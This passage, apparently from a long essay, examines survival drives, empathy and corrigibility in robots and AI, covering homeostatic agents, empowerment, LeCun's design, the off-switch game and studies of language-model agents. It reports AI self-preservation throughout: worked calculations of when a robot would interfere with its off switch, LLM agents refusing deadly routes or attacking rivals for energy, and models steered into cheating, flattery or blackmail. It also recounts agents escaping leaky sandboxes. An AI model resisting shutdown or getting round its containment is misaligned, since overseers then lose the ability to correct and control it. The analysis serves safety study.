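| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the Partner needs it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the Partner is low |

In the last two versions, the Possessor's total drive was its own drive plus half of the Partner's. If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, the total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. Eating leaves the total unchanged, while passing food lowers it to about 0.08, or about 0.37 on average once the risk that the Possessor's own energy drops is included. If the Partner's drive were not counted, passing food would bring the Possessor only that risk. When both agents are low on energy, eating lowers the total to 1.55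 and passing food lowers it only to 3.02, so a Possessor with full empathy feeds itself first.

The Possessor with cognitive empathy had all the information it needed to help the Partner, but let it starve. This is the simplest form of the sociopath in Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument. The Possessor's own run also ended when the Partner starved, but that probably didn't deter it. A homeostatic reward gives an agent nothing for staying at its set point, so an agent that is comfortable when its run ends loses no reward.

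In the second environment, where helping took more effort, the Possessor again delivered food only when the Partner's drive was part of its own. It had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other. Each agent used 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a meal, so it needed a meal about every 33 steps. A delivery and the walk back took about ten steps, which left the Possessor plenty of time to feed itself.

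In the third environment, both agents could move around a field and find food. At each step, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. An injured agent had about 300 steps to live. Agents with affective empathy learned to bring food to an injured partner. Agents without it did not, even though either one might later need rescuing itself.

In these tests, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's energy level, which a real robot would have to infer from what it could observe. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to read expressions by comparing its own with its energy level, and then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. The table shows how many steps both agents survived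 on the row of five squares.

| Use of the Partner's expression | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| As part of the Possessor's own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

An agent that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Partners in the first row probably got almost no food. The figures in the other two rows are uncertain by roughly 370 to 800 steps, and the order of the two trained versions could be due to chance. Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained Possessors to help. An untrained Possessor turns the Partner's expression into an arbitrary number, which in some runs may happen to rise with the Partner's hunger. That would also explain why the results varied so much.

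### Care or self-defence

Yoshida and Man's experiments support the claim that recognising need is not enough to produce help, but they also undermine the idea that empathy grows out of vulnerability. The agents with no link to the Partner were just as vulnerable as the others and did not help. Similarly, a wasp can be hurt and tries to survive, but it will not nurse an injured stranger. The other agents helped because Yoshida and Man had given the Partner's drive half weight.

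The experiments did not include an agent driven only by the Partner's need. In their world, such a Possessor would pass on all its food and starve. A care robot that people keep charged does not have to choose between its own energy and its patient's food, so a designer could reward it for the patient's welfare and leave out the survival drive. The experiments therefore show that an agent with a survival drive needs a link to others to help them, but they don't establish that caring requires a survival drive.

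The agent that learned to read expressions used its own hunger to learn what hunger looks like in others. A defender of the proposal can point out that an agent without needs could not have learned this way. But the method worked because both agents turned energy into expressions by the same rule. A robot with a low battery has no facial muscles or blood sugar, so it could learn little about a hungry person's face from its own states. It would have to learn from examples of people, as existing emotion-recognition systems do.

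None of the experiments involved a threat from the other agent. Suppose a confused patient is twisting a robot's arm. Enduring it adds 10 to the robot's drive. Pushing the patient away prevents this but hurts the patient by 15. With the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, the patient's hurt adds only 7.5 to the robot's drive, so the robot pushes. With a weight of 1, it adds 15, so the robot endures the twisting. As with Fisher's weights, the person's safety depends on a number that somebody has to choose. A robot without its own drive would have no reason to push.

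Empathy can also go wrong without a conflict. The robot's drive responds to the distress it detects, so the robot can satisfy the drive either by relieving the distress or by no longer detecting it. People sometimes avoid visiting a sick friend for the same reason. A robot might leave the room, or keep a patient so heavily sedated that his face shows nothing. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Possessor could not look away from the Partner, so the results don't show whether it would have learned to help or to look away.

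Man and Damasio's reply that an obligatory link would make a feeling robot ethical is therefore best read as a list of requirements. The link must be strong enough to outweigh the robot's own losses, it must track the person's real condition, and the robot must be unable to weaken it. The experiments meet these requirements because the experimenters fixed the link in the code. A robot that discovers its own goals and values, as Man and Damasio hope, would have to do so without changing the link.

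### Keeping options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani of the University of Hertfordshire also combine self-preservation with concern for people, but their robot doesn't need feelings or set points. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from a difficulty with Asimov's laws: a robot cannot follow a rule against "harm" unless it knows what harm is, and even lawyers disagree about that. They propose a quantity that a robot can calculate from its own sensors and motors, called empowerment. It measures how much an agent's possible actions can affect what the agent will later perceive:

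*E* = max *I*(*S*; *A*)

*A* is the agent's choice of action and *S* is its sensor reading afterwards. *I*, the mutual information, measures in bits how much information the sensor reading contains about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A robot that can reach four different squares from the middle of a room has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach two squares in a corridor has 1 bit. A broken robot has zero because it gets the same result whatever it does. A working robot moves to places where its empowerment will be high, which keeps it away from states in which it could no longer act, so designers don't have to set a penalty for breaking down.

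An option counts whether or not the robot uses it. In Salge and Polani's example, a robot near a cliff may prefer to stand where it could jump off, but it won't jump, because it would have few options at the bottom. If its movements are slightly unreliable, it stays further back.

Leu and colleagues (2013) programmed a real robot to follow a person while keeping its empowerment high. The robot stayed away from walls and did not enter a narrow passage between itself and the person, because it would have had little room to move there.

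People can also reduce a robot's empowerment. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a safety system switched the robot off near a person, which made the area around people unattractive to the robot. In a computer game, a companion character that the player could kill with an arrow learned never to stand in the line of fire, even though the player had no wish to shoot. Guckelsberger and colleagues, who built the character, added a "trust" assumption that the player would not choose an action that destroyed it. This made the character less inclined to run away, but would leave it unprotected against a hostile player.

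To make a robot care for others, Salge and Polani have it calculate a person's empowerment as well as its own. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. When the person comes near the beam, the robot's best position is in front of the laser, where its body stops the light and lets the person through. It also keeps a little distance to avoid getting in the person's way. A third quantity, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses, keeps the robot within reach and rewards it for responding predictably. Salge and Polani offer the robot's empowerment, the person's empowerment and this influence as rough substitutes for the Third, First and Second Laws, respectively. They intend the three to be used alongside the robot's main task and do not claim that they amount to a complete ethics.

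If the robot adds the quantities together, its choice again depends on their weights. Suppose the robot has 2 bits of empowerment in the open and 1 bit when it stands by the laser, while the person has 1 bit with the beam in the way and 2 bits without it. At equal weights, helping and not helping both score 3 bits. Any extra weight on the person makes the robot help. In the game, the companion used such a weighted sum, which left out the enemies' own options. It first saved itself, because the player had more health left, and then killed the two enemies threatening the player.

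Empowerment has no set point, so a robot that already has many options still gains from having more. A robot that maximised its own empowerment without limit would keep trying to extend its influence, whereas a homeostatic robot would stop when its needs were met, apart from any precautions for the future.

Each method misses part of the person's wellbeing that the other covers. A care robot linked to a patient's pulse, temperature and blood sugar might keep him in bed all day, because his readings are steadiest there. A robot that preserves his options would let him get up, but it might ignore his toothache, which hurts without limiting where he can go. It would also object if he asked it to lock away his cigarettes, because that would remove an option.

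## Whether a built-in survival drive makes a machine harder to switch off

Switching a robot off removes all of its options, so a robot that acts to keep its options open has a reason to stay on. A robot that avoids pain or hunger may have one too, if its designers count being switched off as a harm. But a robot with no survival drive might also resist, because it can't finish its work while it is off. To judge what a built-in drive adds, we have to separate resistance caused by the drive from resistance caused by the work. Researchers use the term "corrigibility" for a machine's readiness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off.

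### LeCun's architecture

The French computer scientist Yann LeCun published a design with a built-in survival drive while he worked at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine whose behaviour comes from built-in objectives instead of fixed programs or external rewards. He calls the work a position paper and expects it to take many years to get such a machine working. The machine would choose its actions in five steps:

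1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that these actions would lead to.
4. A cost module calculates the machine's "discomfort" in those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action, and starts again.

Usai and Rizzo's robot plans its movements in much the same way. In LeCun's design, the cost of a state *s* has two parts:

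*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*)

The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which measures discomfort in the state itself. LeCun lists signals of excessive force on a robot's body, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, and low energy reserves, which he compares to pain, hunger and instinctive fear. Other terms could make the robot stand up, explore, seek company and find people's pain unpleasant. The TC terms come from a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The weights *u* and *v* set how much each term counts.

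The critic learns from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them. Suppose a robot walks onto a wet ramp, the critic predicts a cost of 2, and a few seconds later the robot falls and records a cost of 8. Training reduces the squared error, here 36, by raising the predicted cost for wet ramps. The robot can then avoid wet ramps before it falls on one. LeCun suggests that emotions such as fear and elation come from such predictions, and concludes that his machines would "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

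He wants designers to fix the intrinsic cost permanently, so that neither learning nor outside interference can alter it. Otherwise, he warns, the machine's behaviour could collapse or drift. For example, a robot that could retrain its own pain signal might learn to report no pain while its motors burned out. The critic must stay trainable because designers can't know in advance which ramps will be slippery.

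The machine's behaviour can change even when the terms are fixed, because a module called the configurator can change their weights so that the machine concentrates on its current task. As with Fisher's weighted costs, a change in the weights can reverse the robot's choice between its own discomfort and a person's pain, but here the machine changes the weights itself while it works. LeCun describes the configurator as the most mysterious part of his proposal.

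He prefers objectives to programmed behaviours because a fixed behaviour may fail when conditions change, while a machine with an objective can find another way to meet it. The same flexibility makes a survival drive less predictable. A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery can only drive to its dock, but a robot that plans can look for any action that keeps its battery full.

### What LeCun has said since

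In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would care about people. In a LinkedIn post that midian182 quotes in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, in which a machine can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to hardwired guardrails. LeCun considers submission to humans and empathy essential, and would add many simpler guardrails, such as not running people over.

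A guardrail rules out an action whatever the robot would gain from it, whereas the 2022 formula adds people's pain to the robot's own discomfort, so enough of one can outweigh the other. A blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces what appears to be a reply by LeCun to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a machine likewise "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun expects such machines to be safe by construction and compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

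A guardrail of submission to humans would apply directly to the off switch, but designers have to express it in a form a machine can compute. Suppose they forbid the robot to keep moving after it hears the word "stop". A planner can satisfy this rule by stopping, or by working where it can't hear anyone. If the designers then forbid it to leave earshot, it may still miss the command in a noisy room or behind a closed door, and the rule doesn't cover people who gesture instead of speaking. LeCun's plan needs a measure of obedience that still works when a capable planner searches for the easiest way to satisfy it, and nobody has yet shown how to build one.

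LeCun remains confident that people will stay in charge of AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be better at solving problems than the scientists they work for, but says that "we will still be their boss". In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried by recent incidents such as the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

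If he is right, no survival drive was involved. But the incident is then also a warning about his own design, because a system can follow its instructions and still do serious harm when its limits fail.

### Does a machine need an instinct to protect itself?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. In their account, animals have that instinct because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced. Animal intelligence evolved as a tool for the same purpose, like horns or claws, whereas an AI system's intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. LeCun and Zador add that some intelligent animals, such as female elephants and orangutans, do not seek dominance.

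The elephant example supports their claim about dominance but not their claim about survival. An elephant that never fights for rank still runs from a fire, and a robot could block its off switch without wanting to rule anyone. The argument from evolution is stronger, and gives good reason to expect that a machine will have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in. But LeCun's later design does build one in, because it penalizes damage and low energy.

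Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine could protect itself without a built-in survival drive. A robot built only to play chess, for example, can't win more games if somebody unplugs it, so staying on serves its goal. He expected sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems to show this tendency unless designers explicitly counteracted it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that staying in operation helps with a very wide range of final goals, though he accepted that a machine might not value survival for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

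Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes Bengio making the same argument. He writes that "nobody gives the system that survival goal" but that staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal.

The argument depends on five premises:

1. The machine chooses actions by predicting how they will affect its goal.
2. It can foresee that someone may switch it off, and has a way to prevent this.
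3. Its goal is unfinished, and the machine has to be running to finish it.
4. Prevention costs less than the expected loss.
5. Nothing else in its goals or rules counts against prevention.

An ordinary vacuum cleaner does not satisfy the first two premises. A delivery robot in a large fleet may not satisfy the third, if another robot can take over and the goal is only that the parcel arrives. If the goal is for that particular robot to deliver the parcel, the third premise holds, so the wording of a goal can determine whether a machine has a reason to resist being switched off.

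Some small-scale experimental evidence supports the argument. Burda and colleagues trained curious agents that avoided dying in video games, although no reward depended on survival. The agents learned this from many restarts, though, and did not need to foresee a shutdown. The result therefore supports the claim that self-protection can arise without an instinct, but not that a machine will reason its way to it.

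In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton makes the stronger claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. He is probably right that it will realise this, but it could still let itself be switched off because preventing that would take too much effort or break a rule.

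Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the first premise as a description of intelligence. A person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee doesn't collect all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop her, so intelligence doesn't have to lead to extreme behaviour. But people have many other goals and habits that make extreme measures unattractive, and the argument is about machines that lack them. People also take modest precautions, such as looking both ways before crossing the road to the café. A robot that took equally modest precautions against being switched off would already be a problem for its operator.

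Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* rejects the fifth premise. It argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals that are controlled from outside, so they need not develop a desire to survive. For example, a robot told to "fetch coffee unless someone tells you to stop" has not failed at its goal if it stops when told. Omohundro would not necessarily disagree, since he made an exception for designs that counteract the tendency. They differ mainly over how hard it is to design such systems properly.

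Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, doubts that self-preservation can be a subgoal. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about surviving only if it had a precarious body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but can overheat when it does. Such a robot might suggest leaving a job until tomorrow, or refuse to go to Mars because the trip is too risky and tell the person asking to go instead.

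Di Paolo's account is about what it takes to care, and a machine can block an off switch without caring about anything. But the account suggests that the vulnerable robots proposed in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* would be hard to command. If self-preservation is a robot's main goal rather than a means to another goal, the robot has a reason to refuse dangerous work as well as shutdown.

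### A worked example

Suppose a robot has a task worth 10. Someone may switch it off before it finishes, with probability *q*, and it can prevent this at a cost of 1. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 10 × (1 − *q*). If it interferes, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. Interference therefore pays when

10*q* > 1

or when *q* is more than 0.1. Once the task is done, the robot has nothing left to lose, so interference never pays.

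If its designers add a survival drive that gives staying on a value of 5, the robot stands to lose 15 before the task is done, so interference is worthwhile when 15*q* > 1, or when *q* is above about 0.067. After the task is done, it still stands to lose 5, so the threshold is 0.2.

By contrast, a drive that counts only damage adds nothing to either calculation if being switched off causes no damage. If switching off a standing robot makes it fall over, and the expected damage is 1.5, part of the motive to resist being switched off returns.

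| What the robot counts | Interferes before the task is done if | Interferes afterwards if |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | *q* > 0.1 | Never |
| Task and survival | *q* > 0.067 | *q* > 0.2 |
| Task and damage, with a harmless shutdown | *q* > 0.1 | Never |
| Task and damage, with a shutdown that causes a fall | *q* > 0.087 | *q* > 0.67 |

Before the task is done, the survival drive makes a difference only when *q* is between 0.067 and 0.1. Above that range, the task alone is enough reason to interfere. The drive matters much more when the task is finished or trivial. A task worth 1 never justifies interference by itself, but adding the survival drive makes interference worthwhile when *q* is above 0.167.

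The task-only robot looks safest in the second column because its job has an end. A security robot that patrols a building every night never finishes its job, and switching it off would always prevent future patrols. Its task therefore gives it a permanent reason to stay on, much as a survival drive would. Designers can reduce this by giving the robot one night's patrol at a time and attaching no value to the next.

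Designers can also penalise interference. If the penalty is 20, on top of the 1 it already loses by interfering, the robot would never interfere in these cases, because the most it could lose from being switched off is 15. But if it later gets a task worth 100, it stands to lose 105, and interference becomes worthwhile above a probability of 0.2. Designers would therefore have to raise the penalty as the work becomes more important, whereas a strict ban on interference would need no such adjustment.

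### What LeCun's module would count

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives "damage to the agent" as an example of intrinsic cost. This suggests that the design belongs in the third row of the table, where the added motive disappears, although three of the design's features could restore that motive.

The first term penalizes low energy. It gives the robot no reason to guard its off button, because pressing the button doesn't drain the battery. But it would give the robot a reason to prevent someone from unplugging its charger, since that does lead to a low battery.

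The critic could also learn to associate shutdown with pain. Suppose technicians usually cut the power while a legged robot is standing, and it falls to the floor. When it restarts, its sensors detect a bent joint. The critic may learn to predict pain when a technician reaches for the switch, and the robot may begin to keep away from technicians. Its designers could avoid this by making the robot sit down before the power goes off, as Digit 5 can.

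The effect also depends on how the robot counts time spent switched off. LeCun allows discomfort to be negative, which represents pleasure. If the robot expects a discomfort of −2 per hour for the next five hours and counts each hour off as zero, being switched off raises its total discomfort by 10. If it expects +2 per hour, being switched off lowers the total by 10, so it has a reason to press the switch itself. Sanchez and colleagues' frightened agent faced a similar choice and lost less by dying early. A drive against pain can therefore make a machine easier to switch off, but an owner would not want a robot that shuts itself down whenever its work becomes uncomfortable.

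### The off-switch game

Russell proposed a different solution, which was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. He analysed the idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

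The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the person. If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting for her decision is then worth the average of *U* with negative values replaced by zero, which is never less than the robot would get by deciding for itself.

Suppose the action is either helpful, with *U* = 10, or harmful, with *U* = −10. If the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being helpful, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting at once. If it waits, the person blocks the action when it is harmful, and the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because her decision gives it information it lacks.

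The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is helpful | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot does better by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, because a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time shouldn't always give way to a toddler playing with the switch. But a machine that is confident and wrong uses the same calculation. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a programming error in a machine's beliefs about people's values can remove its reason to obey a shutdown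 command.

A related problem is that the more the robot learns about what people want, the less it gains from asking them. Its reason to wait for their answer therefore weakens as it becomes more capable.

The person may also know less than the robot. Suppose a robot has checked that a shelf is stable, but its owner can see only that the shelf is leaning. She may switch the robot off for a bad reason, and the robot can predict this. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues found that when the robot and the person have different information, the robot can do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. In many cases, the robot could instead tell her what it knows, if she has good reason to believe it.

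A survival drive weakens the robot's reason to wait because it gives the robot an interest that the person doesn't share. Suppose the robot has 60 per cent confidence and the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Without the drive, waiting is worth 4 and acting at once is worth 2, so the robot waits. The person will switch it off in 44 per cent of cases, 32 per cent because the action is harmful and 12 per cent by mistake. If a modest survival drive makes the robot lose 5 each time it is switched off, waiting is worth only 4 − 2.2 = 1.8, so the robot acts without asking.

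### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

Another approach leaves the robot's goal unchanged and compensates it for being switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined a method of this kind, which makes the machine indifferent to whether someone presses the switch. In the worked example, the robot would receive 10 whenever someone switched it off early. It would then gain nothing by interfering and would still lose 1 for doing so.

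The compensation has to equal what the robot would lose by being switched off, which is 10 in this example. If the compensation is 8, the robot still loses 2, so it benefits from interfering if *q* is more than 0.5. If it is 12, the robot gains 2 and has a reason to provoke people into switching it off. A survival drive worth 5 raises the correct amount to 15, so designers who forget about the drive will set the compensation too low.

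Soares and colleagues also wanted more from a corrigible machine than indifference to being switched off. It should not deceive its programmers, and it should help keep its safety measures working and pass them on to any new system it builds. An indifferent robot doesn't meet these requirements. If its switch breaks, it has no reason to repair the switch, and if it helps design its successor, it has no reason to include one.

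### Drives that later machines inherit

Designers may also carry a survival drive forward without thinking about it. For example, a company could give a cheap robot a drive to avoid damage, keep the component in later models because it works, and eventually connect it to a machine that can plan well enough to act against people.

Fisher comes close to stating this concern, though he doesn't argue that designers will keep a drive out of habit. He recommends self-preservation but warns that it could lead to an "us-or-them scenario" that would be hard to prevent by engineering. He thinks the early years are the most dangerous, when intelligent machines are few, vulnerable and surrounded by frightened people, and he suggests limiting their abilities until they are widespread and accepted. He also expects his weighted sum of costs to work for far more sophisticated machines later, which he presents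 as an advantage.

LeCun's proposal similarly carries concerns about today's robots over to a machine that is supposed to reason and plan. He includes excessive force and low batteries, both ordinary problems for current robots, in the machine's permanent core.

There is good evidence that engineers sometimes keep components that no longer serve a purpose. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996, less than a minute after launch. The inquiry board traced the failure to navigation software from Ariane 4, in which one routine kept running after lift-off although the new rocket didn't need it. The evidence that survival drives persist in this way is much weaker. No drive from the robots described in earlier sections ended up in a far more capable machine that then resisted shutdown. Some designers have dropped earlier features instead of keeping them, as Gadanho did when she replaced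 her robot's named emotions with plain variables.

The rest of the concern is an inference that planning gives a machine more ways to satisfy the same drive. If someone locks the charging room, a simple robot that returns to its charger at 15 per cent waits at the door until its battery is flat. If a planning robot with the same penalty for low energy has learned that staff lock the room on Fridays, it might go in on Thursday and stay there, or hide the key.

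Higher prices may also encourage designers to strengthen the drive, as they did with Speedy. But a machine with the backups that Fisher recommends has little reason to avoid being turned off, as long as it can rely on people to restart it. Backups also weaken the financial case for a strong drive in machines whose value is mostly in their software. Fisher suggests giving machines a stronger sense than people have that they are temporary, or running many copies as a single individual, so that losing one copy matters less. Running many copies this way would help with switching off one robot, but not with switching off all of them.

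Designers can address this concern by limiting the drive or removing it. In the worked example, a survival value below 1 could never justify interference by itself, because interference carries a penalty of 1. Until the task is done, however, it would still slightly increase the incentive to interfere that the task already creates. A drive that counts damage but not shutdown is a better option, and it still protects the hardware.

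Removing a drive is harder in a machine that learns. In LeCun's design, the planner uses the cost module directly, so deleting a term changes its plans immediately. But the critic has already learned to predict the deleted cost, and the machine can also use the results of its planning to train a fast policy that acts without planning. A robot that learned to avoid technicians because shutdown hurt might keep avoiding them after its designers removed the pain. The designers would have to retrain both the critic and the policy, then test the robot with a technician reaching for the switch.

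LeCun's requirement that nothing outside may modify the intrinsic cost makes this harder still. It would protect the machine from hackers and from its own learning, but taken literally it would also stop the owner from fixing a mistake. A designer who wants to protect the module and still be able to correct it needs to give authorised people a way to change it and ensure that the robot's planner cannot count their changes as a loss.

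## Language models: self-preservation that no one designed

LeCun's machine would avoid damage because its designers built that goal into it. Language models, which developers now use to direct software and robots, are trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. They have no battery gauge, no pain sensor and no reward for staying on. If a model protects itself anyway, self-preservation can arise without a designer intending it, and leaving out a survival drive is not enough to prevent it.

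### Where it could come from

One possible source of self-preservation in language models is the text they are trained on. A story that begins "The ship was going down, so Maria" is far more likely to continue with Maria looking for a lifeboat than with her ignoring the danger. To predict the next words well, a model has to learn what people do when their lives are in danger. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and this character may keep some of those habits.

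Self-preservation may also come from reinforcement learning, when developers reward models for finishing tasks. If an error stops a model's program early, for example, the model can earn more rewards by learning to restart it. The model misses the reward whether an error or an operator stops its work, so it may learn to treat both as obstacles.

The wording of a test can also produce the behaviour. If a model is told to solve ten problems and to allow a shutdown after the third, it may keep going because it gives priority to the wrong instruction.

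*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some evidence that assistants absorb traits from fictional human characters they resemble. The researchers trained models further on stories and tested whether the assistant took on the characters' traits. In one set of stories, a type of character responded to insults with subtly harmful advice. In another, only the narration revealed that a type of character liked certain activities, such as working on spreadsheets. Neither trait was a fear of death, and a few chosen stories are a more concentrated influence than the huge mixture of text in ordinary training.

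### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for emotions inside one of them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that predicts text well probably keeps track of people's emotions.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and changes those numbers layer by layer before it chooses the next word. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's numbers over the stories about one emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. The result is a "direction" for that emotion. For example, if the model used only two numbers,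 and they averaged (5, 2) for fear and (3, 2) for all emotions, the fear direction would be (2, 0). Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present in other text. They can also add it to the model's numbers while the model runs, which they call steering.

The directions respond to meaning as well as to particular words. In one test, researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking a painkiller, and the emotion readings changed.

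Steering also changed what Claude preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction to the description of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time before steering, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" direction and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

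Sofroniew and colleagues report that these directions also affect how often Claude cheats on tasks, flatters users or resorts to blackmail in tests. In an example from Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, the model began to cheat on a test when the researchers strengthened the direction for desperation. A threat of shutdown could activate a fear-like or desperate pattern that then affects what the model does.

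Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels them. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects even to the word "functional". He argues that emotions do much more than sort situations and shape outputs, and that Claude has a consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas there is evidence that the same human emotion produces varied brain activity. His objection is about what to call the patterns, which change Claude's behaviour whatever their name.

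The patterns are also not drives. They follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's. The researchers found no lasting emotional state in Claude's activity, although the model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. Gadanho and Hallam's robot had "hormones" that kept its fear going after a collision, but Claude has nothing similar that builds up until the model acts.

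### Agents that need energy to live

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents driven by language models on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching an energy source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill one another and take the victim's energy. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive.

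Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models in their main test of self-preservation. The agents had 20 steps to collect treasure in the north. The route was safe on one map but crossed a poison zone on the other, and the instructions included a warning that any agent stepping on the poison would die soon.

| Model | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, deadly route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
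| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |

Four models therefore followed the task in only a third of trials when the route was deadly. But GPT-4o mini often failed on the safe route too, so the danger clearly made a difference in only three of them. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials per route. If so, 33 per cent means two trials out of six, and the true rate for any one model could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. But the drop is unlikely to be chance, because it occurred in three models.

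In another test, two agents stood side by side. Each had 20 units of energy and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and both Gemini models did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the models that walked into the poison most reliably were among the larger ones.

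Masumori and Ikegami believe that the models learned to protect themselves by training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their results fit this explanation, but the test also encouraged lifelike behaviour. The agents received reports that listed their parent and descendants, and the prompt (the instructions given to a model) asked for their "thoughts and feelings". A model could have treated this as a story about a creature trying to stay alive, and continued it.

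The effect of one added sentence supports this interpretation. When the experimenters told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take the fall as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but the model seems at least as likely to have adopted whichever role the wording suggested. With the same addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

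Refusing to cross the poison could even be a sensible way to do the job. An agent that dies on the way collects no treasure, and someone who sends a robot to fetch something may not want to lose the robot. The experimenters could separate concern for the task from concern for survival by guaranteeing that the treasure would count as delivered even if the agent died. An agent that still refused would be giving up certain success to stay alive.

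In the simulation, some models avoid a death described to them even though they get no reward for surviving, and sometimes they disobey an instruction to do so. This doesn't show that they have a drive that would persist if the wording changed.

### The pain study and its revision

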